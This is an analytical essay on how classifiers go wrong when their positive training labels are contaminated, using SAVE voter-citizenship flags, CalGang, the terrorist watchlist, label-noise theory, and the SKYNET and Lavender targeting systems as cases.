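The Utah figures come from FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026), and the others from The Texas Tribune. Utah first compared its two million voters with driver's license records, then ran only the 71,314 unclear cases through SAVE. Staff then cleared about 94% of the names that remained. Missouri also searched only part of its roll, about 6,000 voters whose citizenship officials already had reason to question. Texas uploaded all 18 million registered voters and got back 2,724 names.

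The errors often came to light because somebody knew the voter. In Boone County, a member of the clerk's staff had helped the second person on the list register to vote at his naturalization ceremony. About 70 Missouri clerks from both parties complained to the speaker of the state House that the lists included neighbors and colleagues they knew to be citizens. A USCIS official later told the state that one voter's result had changed between two searches because the agency had gained access to passport records.

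Finding the remaining errors is harder. Texas requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote while getting a driver's license, but the state did not check those records before sending its lists to the counties, or tell the counties to check them. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica collected data from 97 counties that had checked the records or written to voters. In those counties, more than 5% of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens. That figure is a minimum because it counts only citizens whose status someone had established.

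In Denton County, anywhere from 14% to 83% of the 84 flagged voters could have been citizens. Twelve proved they were citizens, and 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not, although election workers had registered them anyway. The lower figure assumes that the other 58 were all noncitizens, and the higher one assumes that they were all citizens. Frank Phillips, the county's elections administrator, suspected that most of the people on the list were citizens, but he followed state instructions and removed everyone who had not sent proof by the deadline. The county's records now don't distinguish a citizen who overlooked the letter from a noncitizen who had no proof to send.

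Reported error rates can also differ for a single list. SAVE flagged 97 voters in Travis County, Texas. The Texas Tribune reports that in December 2025 the county learned that 11 of them (11%) had already proved their citizenship to the state's Department of Public Safety. The Washington Times (2026), citing a county filing, puts the number at 65 (67%). The higher figure may reflect a later or more thorough check.

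The best overall estimate comes from a December 2026 study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. It found that 22% of the people SAVE flagged as possible noncitizens were US citizens, according to News From The States, in *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). The researchers had detailed data from four jurisdictions, as Nissenbaum (2026) reports in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*. About one in five flags was wrong, but Nissenbaum's article misreports this as SAVE misidentifying at least one in five American voters. In Texas, SAVE flagged fewer than one registered voter in 5,000.

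The center judged that SAVE "performs poorly" as the sole arbiter of citizenship but is valuable as an initial screen. A screen that is wrong 22% of the time can still spare officials a lot of work if they check each name before acting on it. Friedman and Orey, who work at the center, credit SAVE with enabling an April 2026 audit in Utah that found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones among more than two million voter records, whereas the state's earlier review had confirmed only one. Someone who copies SAVE's flags into a training file without checking them is using it as the sole arbiter of citizenship.

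The government's main defense is that SAVE makes no final judgment. The Department of Justice says that the service never reports that a person is not a citizen, only that it sometimes cannot confirm citizenship, and that states are responsible for any voter they remove. TransUnion had defended its "potential match" similarly. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, acknowledged to The Texas Tribune and ProPublica that the system cannot always find the latest information about people born abroad, but said states must decide what to do with the results. A USCIS fact sheet, since taken down, acknowledged the same limitation. It also included instructions for states to take further steps before removing anyone, according to ABC News's *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026).

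Not every state did so. Missouri told clerks to block flagged voters from voting while it checked the results. When asked whether that was a problem, Missouri Secretary of State Denny Hoskins called it a "good point" and said that no system was completely accurate. Texas Secretary of State Jane Nelson called SAVE a "game changer" in October 2025. Jacobson and Sherman report that the following April she wrote to federal officials that counties had obtained proof of citizenship from some of the flagged voters.

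USCIS also points to its accuracy rate. The Washington Times reports that the rate was 98% in 2025, down from 99% the year before, and that the agency had lowered its target from 99% to 97%. The rate measures how often employees reached the right answer in manual checks. It does not contradict the finding that 22% of flagged people were citizens, because the two percentages describe different sets of cases. USCIS says its most common errors involve people born abroad who were citizens from birth, and people who came as children and became citizens automatically through a parent. People in both groups may never have applied for a document that would have updated the government's records.

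In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the expanded system in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), mainly because the system violated privacy and Social Security law. The judge also found that the agencies had used citizenship data they knew to be unreliable, and that states had canceled some citizens' registrations as a result. In September, the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the government resume using the system for now, as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026).

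The wrongly flagged citizens are mostly people born abroad, many of them recently naturalized, so they share features with one another and with actual noncitizens. A classifier trained on the flags could learn to pick out immigrants in general, and the flags contain no information that would correct this error.

### Entry rules that admit too many people

Sometimes a record is about the right person and every fact in it is current, but the label claims more than the record shows. DHS claimed in July 2026 to have found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Groves (2026) reports in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that, according to state officials, most of them had applied to register but were still in "pending" status and had never been on the rolls. Those people may well have been noncitizens, as DHS said, but they were not voters, and the state's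 safeguards were working because it had not approved their applications.

Police databases of gang members raise the same problem on a larger scale. California's police forces share one called CalGang, which listed more than 150,000 people in 2015. An officer could generally add someone who met two criteria from a list. These ranged from fairly strong evidence, such as admitting membership, to much weaker evidence, such as wearing gang clothing, spending time in a gang's area or being seen with its members. A teenager whose brother belonged to a gang could meet two of the criteria by walking home with him.

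The California State Auditor reviewed the database in *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016). Auditors checked the entries for 100 people at four agencies for evidence supporting each criterion an officer had recorded. The files did not support including 13 of those people. Of the 563 criteria recorded, 131 (23%) lacked adequate support. The auditors also found 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when officers entered them. For 28 of them, the recorded reason was that they had admitted being gang members. More than 600 people had removal dates beyond the five-year limit, in many cases by more than a century.

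The auditors checked whether officers had followed the entry rule, so the 13% doesn't estimate how many people in CalGang were not gang members. The teenager walking home with his brother would have passed their check. To measure contamination, they would have needed independent evidence about who belonged to a gang, and a definition of belonging that did not rely on the same criteria. The wrong entries also would not have been a random sample of Californians, because people who live near gang members or are related to them are more likely to meet the weaker criteria. A classifier trained on CalGang could therefore learn to recognize a neighborhood instead of gang membership.

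Under CalGang's policies, an entry was a pointer to police files, not grounds for action by itself. But three law enforcement agencies told the auditor they used the database to screen people for jobs or military service. In 2017 California passed a law that put its Department of Justice in charge of CalGang and required new rules for adding people. In 2020, after prosecutors accused Los Angeles Police Department officers of falsifying the cards they used to record gang membership, the state attorney general barred other agencies from using the police department's entries. By then the database had shrunk to about 78,000 people, and the police department had supplied roughly a quarter of them.

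The US terrorist watchlist has an even looser entry rule, because it covers suspicion as well as conduct. Agencies nominate people, and the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center, set up in 2003, decides whether to include them. The usual standard is reasonable suspicion that someone is involved in terrorism, which requires far less evidence than a conviction. The government defends this standard by arguing that the list exists to prevent attacks, so it must include people before they have done anything.

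The Justice Department's Inspector General has audited the terrorist watchlist several times. The *Follow-up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2007) examined 105 records that had already passed the center's routine quality checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. The list then held more than 700,000 records, and some people had several records under different names. An error in a record can cause border officers to stop the wrong traveler or miss the person listed, though it does not mean that the person listed is innocent.

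The next major audit, *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), mainly found outdated suspicion. Of 68,669 identities the FBI had nominated, 35% were tied to cases that no longer carried a terrorism designation. The FBI was late to remove the subject in 72% of the closed investigations the auditors reviewed. It agreed to the Inspector General's recommendations, and a 2014 audit found that its procedures had improved, but the list has continued to grow. In a court filing, the government said the list had about 1.2 million people in 2017, including about 4,600 US citizens or permanent residents.

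Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford, was stopped at San Francisco's airport in 2005 because she was on the no-fly list, the part of the watchlist that bars people from boarding aircraft. An FBI agent had filled in the nomination form incorrectly and had not meant to put her there, but this became public only at a trial in December 2013, after years of litigation. Most people on the list have no such opportunity to uncover a mistake, since the government ordinarily neither confirms nor denies that a person is on it.

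No one has published the share of watchlisted people who are terrorists, and the share of wrong names depends on what the list is meant to capture. If the target is "people whom an agency had reason to suspect", the list may be fairly accurate apart from clerical errors and closed cases. If the target is "people who would carry out an attack", contamination is probably very high, because the 1.2 million people on the list far outnumber everyone who has ever taken part in one. A classifier trained on the list would learn whom agencies tend to suspect.

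## What does a classifier learn when some of its positive examples are wrong?

Random contamination changes a classifier's scores but can leave its ranking of cases intact. If the contamination depends on the cases' features, it can reverse the ranking, placing a group with few true members above a group with many.

### The mixture behind the labels

Let P be the distribution of features among true members, Q the distribution among the wrong positives, and N the distribution among outsiders in general. If a share c of the positive examples is wrong, the labeled positives follow the mixture

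(1 − c)P + cQ.

Write p(x), q(x) and n(x) for how common the features x are in each group. With unlimited data, a classifier that compares the labeled positives with a sample of outsiders ranks cases by how much more common their features are among the positives:

[(1 − c)p(x) + cq(x)] / n(x) = (1 − c) × p(x)/n(x) + c × q(x)/n(x).

With clean labels it would rank them by p(x)/n(x) alone.

If contamination is random, Q equals N. Then q(x)/n(x) is 1 for every case, and the ratio becomes (1 − c) × p(x)/n(x) + c. This increases linearly with p(x)/n(x), so cases keep the ranking they had with clean labels. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) extends a 2013 paper by Clayton Scott and others that covers the more general case where the negative examples are contaminated too. The ranking then stays the same as long as the two contamination shares add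 up to less than one.

Contamination does change the scores, and the right cut-off changes with them. At 30% random contamination, a ratio of 10 becomes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3, or 7.3, so a builder who leaves the cut-off at 10 will flag only cases whose true ratio is at least 13.9. Only a ratio of 1 stays the same. A cut-off of 1 minimizes the balanced error, which is the average of the share of members missed and the share of outsiders flagged. Blanchard and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Aditya Menon and others with showing that no other measure built from those two error rates keeps the same best cut-off under contamination.

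Their own application comes close to purely random contamination. Inspectors identify nuclear material by the neutrons it emits, but the material also emits gamma rays, which their detectors pick up too. About half of a sample recorded as neutrons may be gamma rays. These gamma rays are much like those in the comparison sample, so the mislabeled positives are roughly a random sample of the other class.

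If Q differs from N, the second term varies from case to case. Features that are rare among outsiders in general but common among the wrong positives get a large bonus. A case x′ that should rank below x overtakes it when

c × [q(x′)/n(x′) − q(x)/n(x)] > (1 − c) × [p(x)/n(x) − p(x′)/n(x′)].

The left side is the extra bonus that x′ gets from the errors, and the right side is the lead that x has from true members. More contamination increases the left side and shrinks the right side.

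### Unlabeled people as stand-in negatives

A list of gang members does not come with a list of people known not to be in a gang. People building a classifier from such a list often use the rest of the population as negatives, although some of those people are also gang members. Researchers call learning from this kind of data positive-unlabeled learning. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives medical records as an example, since many patients not diagnosed with a disease have it.

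Most methods assume that the labeled positives are a uniform random sample of all positives. If one positive in ten is labeled, the fraction of any group that is labeled is one-tenth of the fraction that is positive. Ranking groups by their labeled fraction then puts them in the right order, and dividing by one-tenth recovers the true fractions. The assumption often fails. For instance, patients with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor, so a classifier may rank severe cases too high even if every diagnosis is correct.

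Bekker and Davis define positive-unlabeled learning so that every labeled positive is genuine. The mixture model above is more general and allows contamination in both the positives and the stand-in negatives. Menon, in *Learning from noisy binary labels*, treats positive-unlabeled learning as a special case of this model in which the stand-in negatives include some members. If the stand-in negatives are a random sample of the population, the share of members among them equals the base rate, b. By Blanchard and colleagues' condition, random wrong positives then leave the order intact as long as c + b is less than one, which means that the labeled group contains a larger share of members than the population does.

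For a class that makes up one person in a thousand, random contamination could therefore reach 99% without reversing the order, given unlimited data. With a realistic number of labels, chance variation would hide the pattern at much lower levels of contamination.

### Two profiles in a population of a million

Suppose a population of 1,000,000 includes 1,000 members of the target class. Profile A fits 2,000 people, including 800 members, and profile B fits 500 people, including only 10 members. The other 190 members are scattered among everyone else. A labeling rule marks 100 people as positive, and the classifier ranks each group by the share of its people marked positive. The last three columns give the expected shares.

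| Group | People | Members | All 100 labels correct | 30 wrong at random | 30 wrong, all from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A | 2,000 | 800 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Profile B | 500 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.14% | 6.1% |
| Everyone else | 997,500 | 190 | 0.002% | 0.004% | 0.001% |

When all 100 labels are correct, one member in ten is labelled, and 80 of the labels fall in profile A and one in profile B. When 30 labels are wrong, the 70 correct ones include, on average, 56 in A and 0.7 in B. The 30 errors are spread at random over 999,000 outsiders, so hardly any land in either profile. The labelled share of A therefore stays about 20 times that of B, although a fixed cut-off of 3% would now flag nobody.

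If all 30 errors come from profile B, then B has 30.7 labels among 500 people and ranks first, even though 98% of its people are outsiders. A classifier that flags the top 500 people would pick everyone in B and find 10 members. With clean labels, it would pick 500 people from A and find about 200 members.

The order reverses at a fairly low level of contamination, about 16%. With 100 labels, A's labeled share is 80(1 − c)/2,000 and B's is [(1 − c) + 100c]/500, so B leads when c is above about 0.16.

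Even if only 14 of the 30 wrong labels fell in B and the other 16 were random, B's labeled share would still be slightly higher than A's. But B has to be small enough for the errors to be concentrated. If it had 5,000 people and the same 2% share of members, 30 wrong labels would raise its labeled share to only about 0.7%, well below A's.

The reversal also requires the file to contain features that distinguish B from the rest of the population. Without such features, the 30 wrong labels are spread over 998,000 people whom the classifier can't tell apart, and A still ranks first. Whether contamination is random or feature-dependent therefore depends on which features are recorded, and a developer who adds features to a file may enable the classifier to learn the errors.

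The harm from the wrong order depends on how many people the classifier flags. At 500 flags it finds 10 members instead of 200. At 2,000 flags it picks all of B and three-quarters of A, and finds 610 members instead of 800. At 2,500 flags both orders pick the same people, so the error makes no difference.

Correcting for missing labels can make the mistake look more convincing. A developer who has 100 labels and knows that there are 1,000 members may assume that one member in ten is labeled and multiply every labeled share by ten. The estimated share of members would then be 61% in B, where the true share is 2%, and 28% in A, where it is 40%.

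### Errors that depend on features but keep the order

Some results in the theory of label errors seem to contradict this example. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) distinguishes random classification noise, which has one error rate for all cases, from Massart noise, whose rate varies with the features, and Tsybakov noise, which is commonly tied to how close a case is to the class boundary. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) gives general conditions under which label errors leave the best yes-or-no decision unchanged for every case, even when the error rate varies.

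In the simplest case, members and outsiders with the same features are equally likely to be mislabeled. If a group has a share η of members and a fraction f of its labels is flipped, with f below one half, its share of positive labels is (1 − 2f)η + f. The errors move the share toward one half but never past it, so a classifier that flags every group above one half makes the same decisions as before.

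Wrong labels can change how a classifier ranks groups even when they don't change which groups it accepts. Suppose 10% of one group and 30% of another belong to the target class, and annotators flip 40% of the labels in the first group and none in the second. Positive labels then make up 42% of the first group and 30% of the second. A classifier with a cut-off of one half still correctly rejects both groups, but one that ranks them will put the first above the second, even though the second has the larger share of target members.

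Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that a developer using any cut-off other than one half has to know how the flip rate varies to make the right decisions. Searches for a rare type of person usually need a lower cut-off. In the two-profile example, a cut-off of one half would flag nobody, because no group has a labeled share above 6.1%.

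Menon and colleagues also describe errors that depend on features and still preserve the ranking, mainly errors that become more common as cases get harder to tell apart. For wrong positives alone, the condition is easy to derive. Let e be the chance that a member has a label and ρ the chance that an outsider with given features has one. The labeled share of a group is then

eη + ρ(1 − η).

If ρ is always below e and does not fall as η rises, a group with a larger share of members has a higher labeled share. Wrong positives who closely resemble true members therefore do little harm to the ranking. The order can reverse when the wrong positives come from a group in which members are rare. In the example, a member has a 7% chance of a label and an outsider in B has a 6.1% chance. Members are still more likely to be labeled than any kind of outsider, but almost everyone in B is an outsider with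 an unusually high chance of a label.

Label errors near the boundary between classes can have mild effects, as an experiment with handwritten digits shows. Menon and colleagues took images of sixes and sevens, removed the most ambiguous ones, and flipped the labels of the rest with a probability that was highest near the boundary. They repeated this 25 times at each noise level and tested on clean labels. A linear classifier was right 98.7% of the time with 16% of the training labels flipped and 94.5% with 30% flipped. Accuracy fell to 69% with 45% flipped, a noise level close to the point where labels contain no information.

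### Testing on labels from the same rule

The two-profile example shows how misleading it can be to test a classifier on held-out labels from the same rule. Suppose the developer tests two classifiers on a second batch of 100 labels, of which 30 are again wrong and come from profile B. Each classifier is allowed to flag 500 people.

| People flagged | Labels found, out of 100 | Actual members found |
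|---|---|---|
| Everyone in profile B | 31 | 10 |
| 500 people from profile A | 14 | 200 |

Five hundred people picked at random would include an average of 0.05 labeled people, so the faulty classifier appears to do about 600 times better than chance. It also scores more than twice as high as the better classifier, so a developer who relied on this test would choose the classifier that finds one-twentieth as many members.

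Feature-dependent errors in the test labels can make a bad classifier look good, but random errors make a good one look worse than it is, because no classifier can predict them. A classifier that flags everyone in profile A finds 80% of the true members, but it appears to find only 56% when measured against labels with 30 random errors.

Comparing several classifiers may not expose the problem either. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, Karr and Ruane (2026) trained four kinds of classifier to decide which of three viruses a short piece of DNA came from. They then randomly changed more and more of the letters in the training sequences. Once they had changed about three-quarters of the letters, all four classifiers assigned nearly everything to the same virus, so they agreed with each other but were mostly wrong. Karr and Ruane point out that classifiers treat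 their training data as the truth, whatever the data are.

Relabeling the same cases helps with random errors, since a majority vote will usually correct them. It helps much less when the same cases are mislabeled every time. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compared the two kinds of error in data sets of linked items by generating wrong labels ten times. Errors that depended only on an item's class were spread evenly across the items in that class. Errors generated with a large language model repeatedly fell on the same items, which tended to be ones that a classifier also labeled with low confidence.

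### Experiments with random errors

An early test on real data came from astronomy. The Palomar Transient Factory photographed the sky repeatedly and subtracted an older image from each new one to find objects that had changed, such as exploding stars. Most apparent changes were artifacts. In *Using Machine Learning for Discovery in Synoptic Survey Imaging* (2012), Brink, Richards and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to separate real objects from artifacts. They had 78,448 labeled detections, 14,781 of them real.

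Brink and colleagues then flipped a random share of the training labels, at 20 levels from 0.1% to 15%. With the cut-off set to let through 1% of artifacts, the classifier missed about 13% of real objects, and this barely changed until they had flipped nearly 10% of the labels. Because artifacts outnumbered real objects by more than four to one, a 10% flip rate meant about a third of the examples labeled "real" were artifacts. When they flipped labels in the test data instead, the measured performance got worse, although the classifier had learned from unaltered labels.

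They concluded that a large training set with some errors is better than a small perfect one. Their experiment supports this only for random errors, and some of the errors already in their data were probably not random. They built the artifact sample by picking detections at random and removing the known real objects. Any real objects left in it were ones that earlier software had missed, and these may well have had something in common, such as being faint.

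Cannings and colleagues ran a more extreme test with simulated data. One class made up 90% of the cases and the other 10%, and they flipped 30% of all labels at random. About 79% of the examples labeled as the rarer class were then wrong, but two flexible methods, k-nearest neighbors and a support vector machine, still came close to the lowest possible error rate of 7% as the training set grew. Linear discriminant analysis did not do so. It assumes that each class is normally distributed and separates the classes with a straight line. In this setup the flips shift the line without changing its direction, so the method still ranks cases correctly but puts the cut-off in the wrong place.

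Random errors can do more damage to some simple classifiers. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio, who showed that randomly flipped labels can make a common family of training methods no better than guessing when limited to straight-line boundaries. The guarantee that the order stays the same applies to a classifier flexible enough to represent the true pattern.

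A large neural network can be so flexible that it memorizes its training data, reproducing each label, right or wrong, without finding any rule behind it. But Devansh Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks fit correctly labeled examples faster than wrongly labeled ones. Networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples first and isolated exceptions later. A developer who stops training early may therefore get a network that has learned the pattern but not yet the random errors.

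Thirty wrong labels scattered over a million people are isolated exceptions, but if all thirty fall among 500 people with the same profile, they form a pattern that a network may learn as early as the correct one.

Karr and Ruane randomly changed the virus names on a growing share of the training sequences, and the effect varied by classifier. A decision tree was largely unaffected, and a random forest performed well until the share reached about 75%. This is roughly what theory predicts for three classes. If the wrong labels are split evenly between the other two viruses, the correct label remains the most common one until two-thirds of the labels are wrong. Their neural network behaved erratically at much lower shares, but it had only one hidden neuron per layer, so this result is little evidence of how modern networks would behave.

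### Experiments with errors that share features

Recent experiments suggest that some classifiers outperform others mainly when label errors are random. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) tested a medical-image classifier whose final stage is a small adjustable quantum circuit. With 30% or more of the labels flipped at random, it outperformed the comparison models on all six image collections. The paper does not report the same advantage when the chance of an error depended on how ambiguous the image was. The final stage can represent only fairly smooth patterns, which keeps it from memorizing scattered errors. Errors on ambiguous images partly follow the structure of the classes, so they also form a partly smooth pattern.

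It also matters how plausible the wrong labels are. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes labels replaced by a particular similar class as harder for image classifiers than labels replaced by any other class at random, because the wrong labels look believable. Random flips are still popular in tests because they are easy to control. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) uses them for that reason, along with feature-dependent errors, which it describes as closer to the mistakes real annotators make.

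The most detailed evidence on how errors cluster comes from Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. They distorted photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. Four trained image classifiers labeled each distorted photograph, and one of the four labels was picked at random. They then trained new classifiers on the original photographs with these labels and tested them on correctly labeled ones. For comparison, they used an existing set of labels that deliberately imperfect classifiers had given to undistorted photographs.

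Distortion often pushed many classes toward the same wrong answer, which Islam and colleagues call an attractor class. Heavy visual noise, for example, makes a bird look like a frog among leaves. The table shows four sets of labels with high error rates.

| Source of the errors | Wrong labels | Attractor class and its gain in share of labels | Labels in that class that are correct | Accuracy after ordinary training |
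|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | 47.8% | Truck, +8 points | 38.8% | 63.3% |
| Loss of contrast | 47.3% | Cat, +19 points | 26.2% | 59.1% |
| Visual noise | 49.2% | Frog, +22 points | 24.1% | 60.6% |
| Pixelation | 58.2% | Truck, +20 points | 27.3% | 46.5% |

The first three sets have nearly the same share of wrong labels, so they give the fairest comparison. Accuracy after ordinary training was only three or four points lower when the errors were concentrated in an attractor class. At error rates of about 11% and 19%, there was almost no difference. Even the errors in the comparison set depended on the features to some degree, so the experiment has no purely random group and measures the effect of making errors more concentrated.

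The difference was much larger for Co-Teaching, a training method that keeps the examples a network fits easily and sets aside the rest, on the assumption that wrong labels are hard to fit. Its accuracy was 65.8% on the comparison set, but 42.8% with loss of contrast and 44.9% with visual noise. Islam and colleagues explain that the wrong labels had become as easy to fit as the correct ones, so the method kept many of them and discarded useful examples.

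Average accuracy over ten classes also doesn't show much of what happened to individual labels. In the visual-noise set, 76% of the examples labeled "frog" were something else, many of them mislabeled for the same reason. A classifier trained on this set to detect only frogs would have had mostly wrong positive examples.

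## What happened when intelligence agencies trained classifiers on loosely defined suspects?

The US National Security Agency (NSA) used machine learning to look for al-Qaeda couriers among Pakistan's phone users. The Israeli military reportedly used it to look for members of armed groups in Gaza. Both had trouble finding enough confirmed members to train on, and both reportedly widened the set of positive examples.

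Leaked slides about SKYNET, the American system, describe its training method and test results but not what anyone did with its output. Anonymous officers have described in detail how Lavender, the Israeli system, was used, but the Israeli military denies much of what they say, and the system's training data remain secret.

### Seven phones and a keyword search

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces 20 NSA slides dated June 5, 2012. The analysts had "a handful of courier selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) and wanted to find other people who used their phones in similar ways. They worked from metadata, which record when and where a phone connects to the network but not what its user says. They compared phones on 80 features of use and movement rather than tracing calls to or from known suspects, and eventually scored about 55 million phones that had been in Pakistan and had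 not left the region. One chart showed that couriers' phones connected to more cell towers than typical phones, which the analysts took to mean that couriers traveled more.

They started with only seven positives, each a phone number paired with a SIM card identity. For negatives, they took 100,000 random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier, a fairly safe assumption for such a rare class. To test a classifier, they removed one of the seven phones, trained on the other six, and checked how high the removed phone scored.

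Their first method averaged the known couriers' features and scored other phones by how close they came to that average. It did poorly, so they switched to a random forest. To find more positive examples, they then searched Anchory, a database of intelligence reports, for the word "courier" together with the code S2I11, and collected the phone numbers in the matching reports. They kept only mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.

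| Positives used in training | Method | False alarm rate when half the positives are missed | Mean reciprocal rank | Already under surveillance, top 500 | Already under surveillance, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random order | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 7 couriers | Distance from average | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given | not given |
| 7 couriers | Random forest | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
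| 7 couriers plus phones from reports | Random forest | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

The false alarm rate is the share of random phones that score above the cut-off. The mean reciprocal rank measures how close to the top the known positives rank. A phone in second place counts as 1/2 and a phone in hundredth place as 1/100, and the measure is the average of these fractions. The last two columns count phones the agency had already chosen for surveillance, which it called "tasked".

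With the extra positives, the false alarm rate fell by a factor of more than 20, and four times as many tasked phones appeared in the top 500. The analysts concluded that they were "on the right track", although the mean reciprocal rank got worse.

### How a travel filter can improve the score

The analysts had chosen their new positives partly by travel, which was also one of the classifier's features. This overlap can lower the measured false alarm rate without helping anyone find couriers.

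Suppose the reports mention 100 phones. Couriers own 20 of them, and the other 80 belong to relatives, drivers, reporters and people who came up in passing. Half of the couriers' phones (10) and a quarter of the others (20) have unusual travel patterns. A crude classifier that flags unusual travel will find 30 of the 100 phones and miss 70%. If the analysts discard every phone without unusual travel, the same classifier will find all 30 that are left, and its measured miss rate will drop to zero. But it will still find only 10 of the 20 couriers and flag as many random phones as before. The analysts can then raise the cut-off until it misses half of those 30 phones, which will also lower the false alarm rate.

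The filter in this example makes the labels more accurate, reducing contamination from 80% to 67%. But the 80 people wrongly labeled positive at first had varied travel patterns, while the 20 who remain all travel unusually. The filter has removed the errors that a classifier would have found hard to learn and kept the ones it can learn easily. It has also removed every courier who travels like an ordinary person. The remaining examples all share unusual travel, so a classifier trained on them may learn to find frequent travelers.

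Whether this explains SKYNET's improvement depends on which phones the analysts tested it on. In the earlier test, they held out each of the seven couriers in turn. It is unclear from the slides whether they tested the classifier trained on the larger set only on those seven or also on phones from the reports. If they also used phones from the reports, easier test cases could explain much of the fall from 0.18% to 0.008%.

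The worse mean reciprocal rank does not prove that the classifier had drifted away from couriers, because this measure can worsen while the false alarm rate improves, even on the same seven phones. Suppose that, with each courier's phone ranked separately against the 100,000 random phones, the best four at first came 2nd, 5th, 150th and 181st, and the other three came far lower. A cut-off that caught those four would let through 180 random phones, or 0.18%, and the mean reciprocal rank would be about 1/9.8. If the same four came 7th, 8th, 8th and 9th after the change, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.008%, but the mean reciprocal rank would worsen to about 1/14. These invented ranks nearly reproduce the NSA's figures. In this scenario, the added phones helped the classifier with typical couriers and hurt it only with the most obvious ones, which most users would consider an improvement.

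With seven test cases, moving one phone up or down can change either measure a lot. Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation was inadequate.

### Phones already under surveillance

The count of tasked phones seems to offer more independent support. Five hundred phones picked at random would include 0.64 tasked phones on average, while the final classifier's top 500 included 21. However, phones that appear in intelligence reports are more likely to be under surveillance already. The slides do not show whether the analysts removed the training phones before counting, so some of the 16 additional hits may have been phones the classifier was trained on.

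The NSA also assigned the tasking label itself. A tasked phone is one that someone at the agency found worth monitoring, and it might belong to a courier, a commander or someone who merely knew one. A classifier that had learned to identify people who interest the NSA would therefore do well on this test. Among the other 479 phones, the analysts reported many untasked ones with "interesting travel patterns", nearly the same wording they had used for the filter.

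One slide names Ahmed Zaidan, who worked for the broadcaster Al Jazeera and probably owned the highest-scoring phone among those that had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore. It also gives his number in TIDE, the US government's central database of known and suspected terrorists, so the analysts may have counted him as a success. But a journalist who covers armed groups has reason to visit the same cities as their couriers, and an entry in a terrorism database can reflect suspicion alone. Even if Zaidan was only doing his job, a classifier that finds people by how they travel would be likely to give him a high score.

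The slides include no record of a strike or arrest resulting from a SKYNET score. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise told SC Magazine that the algorithm was probably advisory and that he would expect, or at least hope, that human analysts made the final decisions. Human review matters because even the lowest false alarm rate, applied to 55 million phones, would flag thousands of people who were not couriers. The slides also do not include the number of phones added from reports, or how many of their owners an analyst had identified as couriers. The labeling rule in the slides could easily redirect a classifier, but the results do not establish that it did.

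### What officers said about Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham with the Hebrew news site Local Call. Its sources, six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023, said that an Israeli system called Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People above a threshold became potential targets for bombing. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people.

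By these accounts, a shortage of known examples was part of the problem from the start. After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that Israel did not know who the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. Lavender's builders therefore had to find a large group of people by training the system on records of those Israel already knew about.

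A source who had worked with the data science team that trained the system said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included civil defense workers, who do rescue work, and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. He argued that this would put other people at risk as well, because a system that had learned from these workers' communication patterns would also give high scores to others with "a civilian communication profile".

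His warning describes feature-dependent contamination. Civil defense workers probably have recognizable calling patterns, since they talk to each other, hospitals and local government officials. Labeling some of them positive would give a program a pattern it could find in their colleagues.

Other officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defense workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Not all of these errors are evidence of bad training labels. Even a classifier trained on perfect labels would flag a man who shares a militant's name, or who uses a militant's old phone, if it received the militant's data as his. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target gave his phone to a son, a brother or "just a random man". If he was right, errors in linking people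 to phones caused more wrong flags than the loose definition did, at least among the errors that officers recognized.

The error count might leave out civil defense workers who were wrongly flagged, because an officer who believed that "Hamas operative" included them would have recorded the flags as correct.

### Ninety percent of what?

According to the sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found the system 90% accurate "in identifying an individual's affiliation with Hamas". The army then approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to examine the evidence behind each name. Several sources said that the only remaining check on a junior target's identity was to confirm that the person was a man, which took about 20 seconds and could not detect a civilian man selected by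 mistake.

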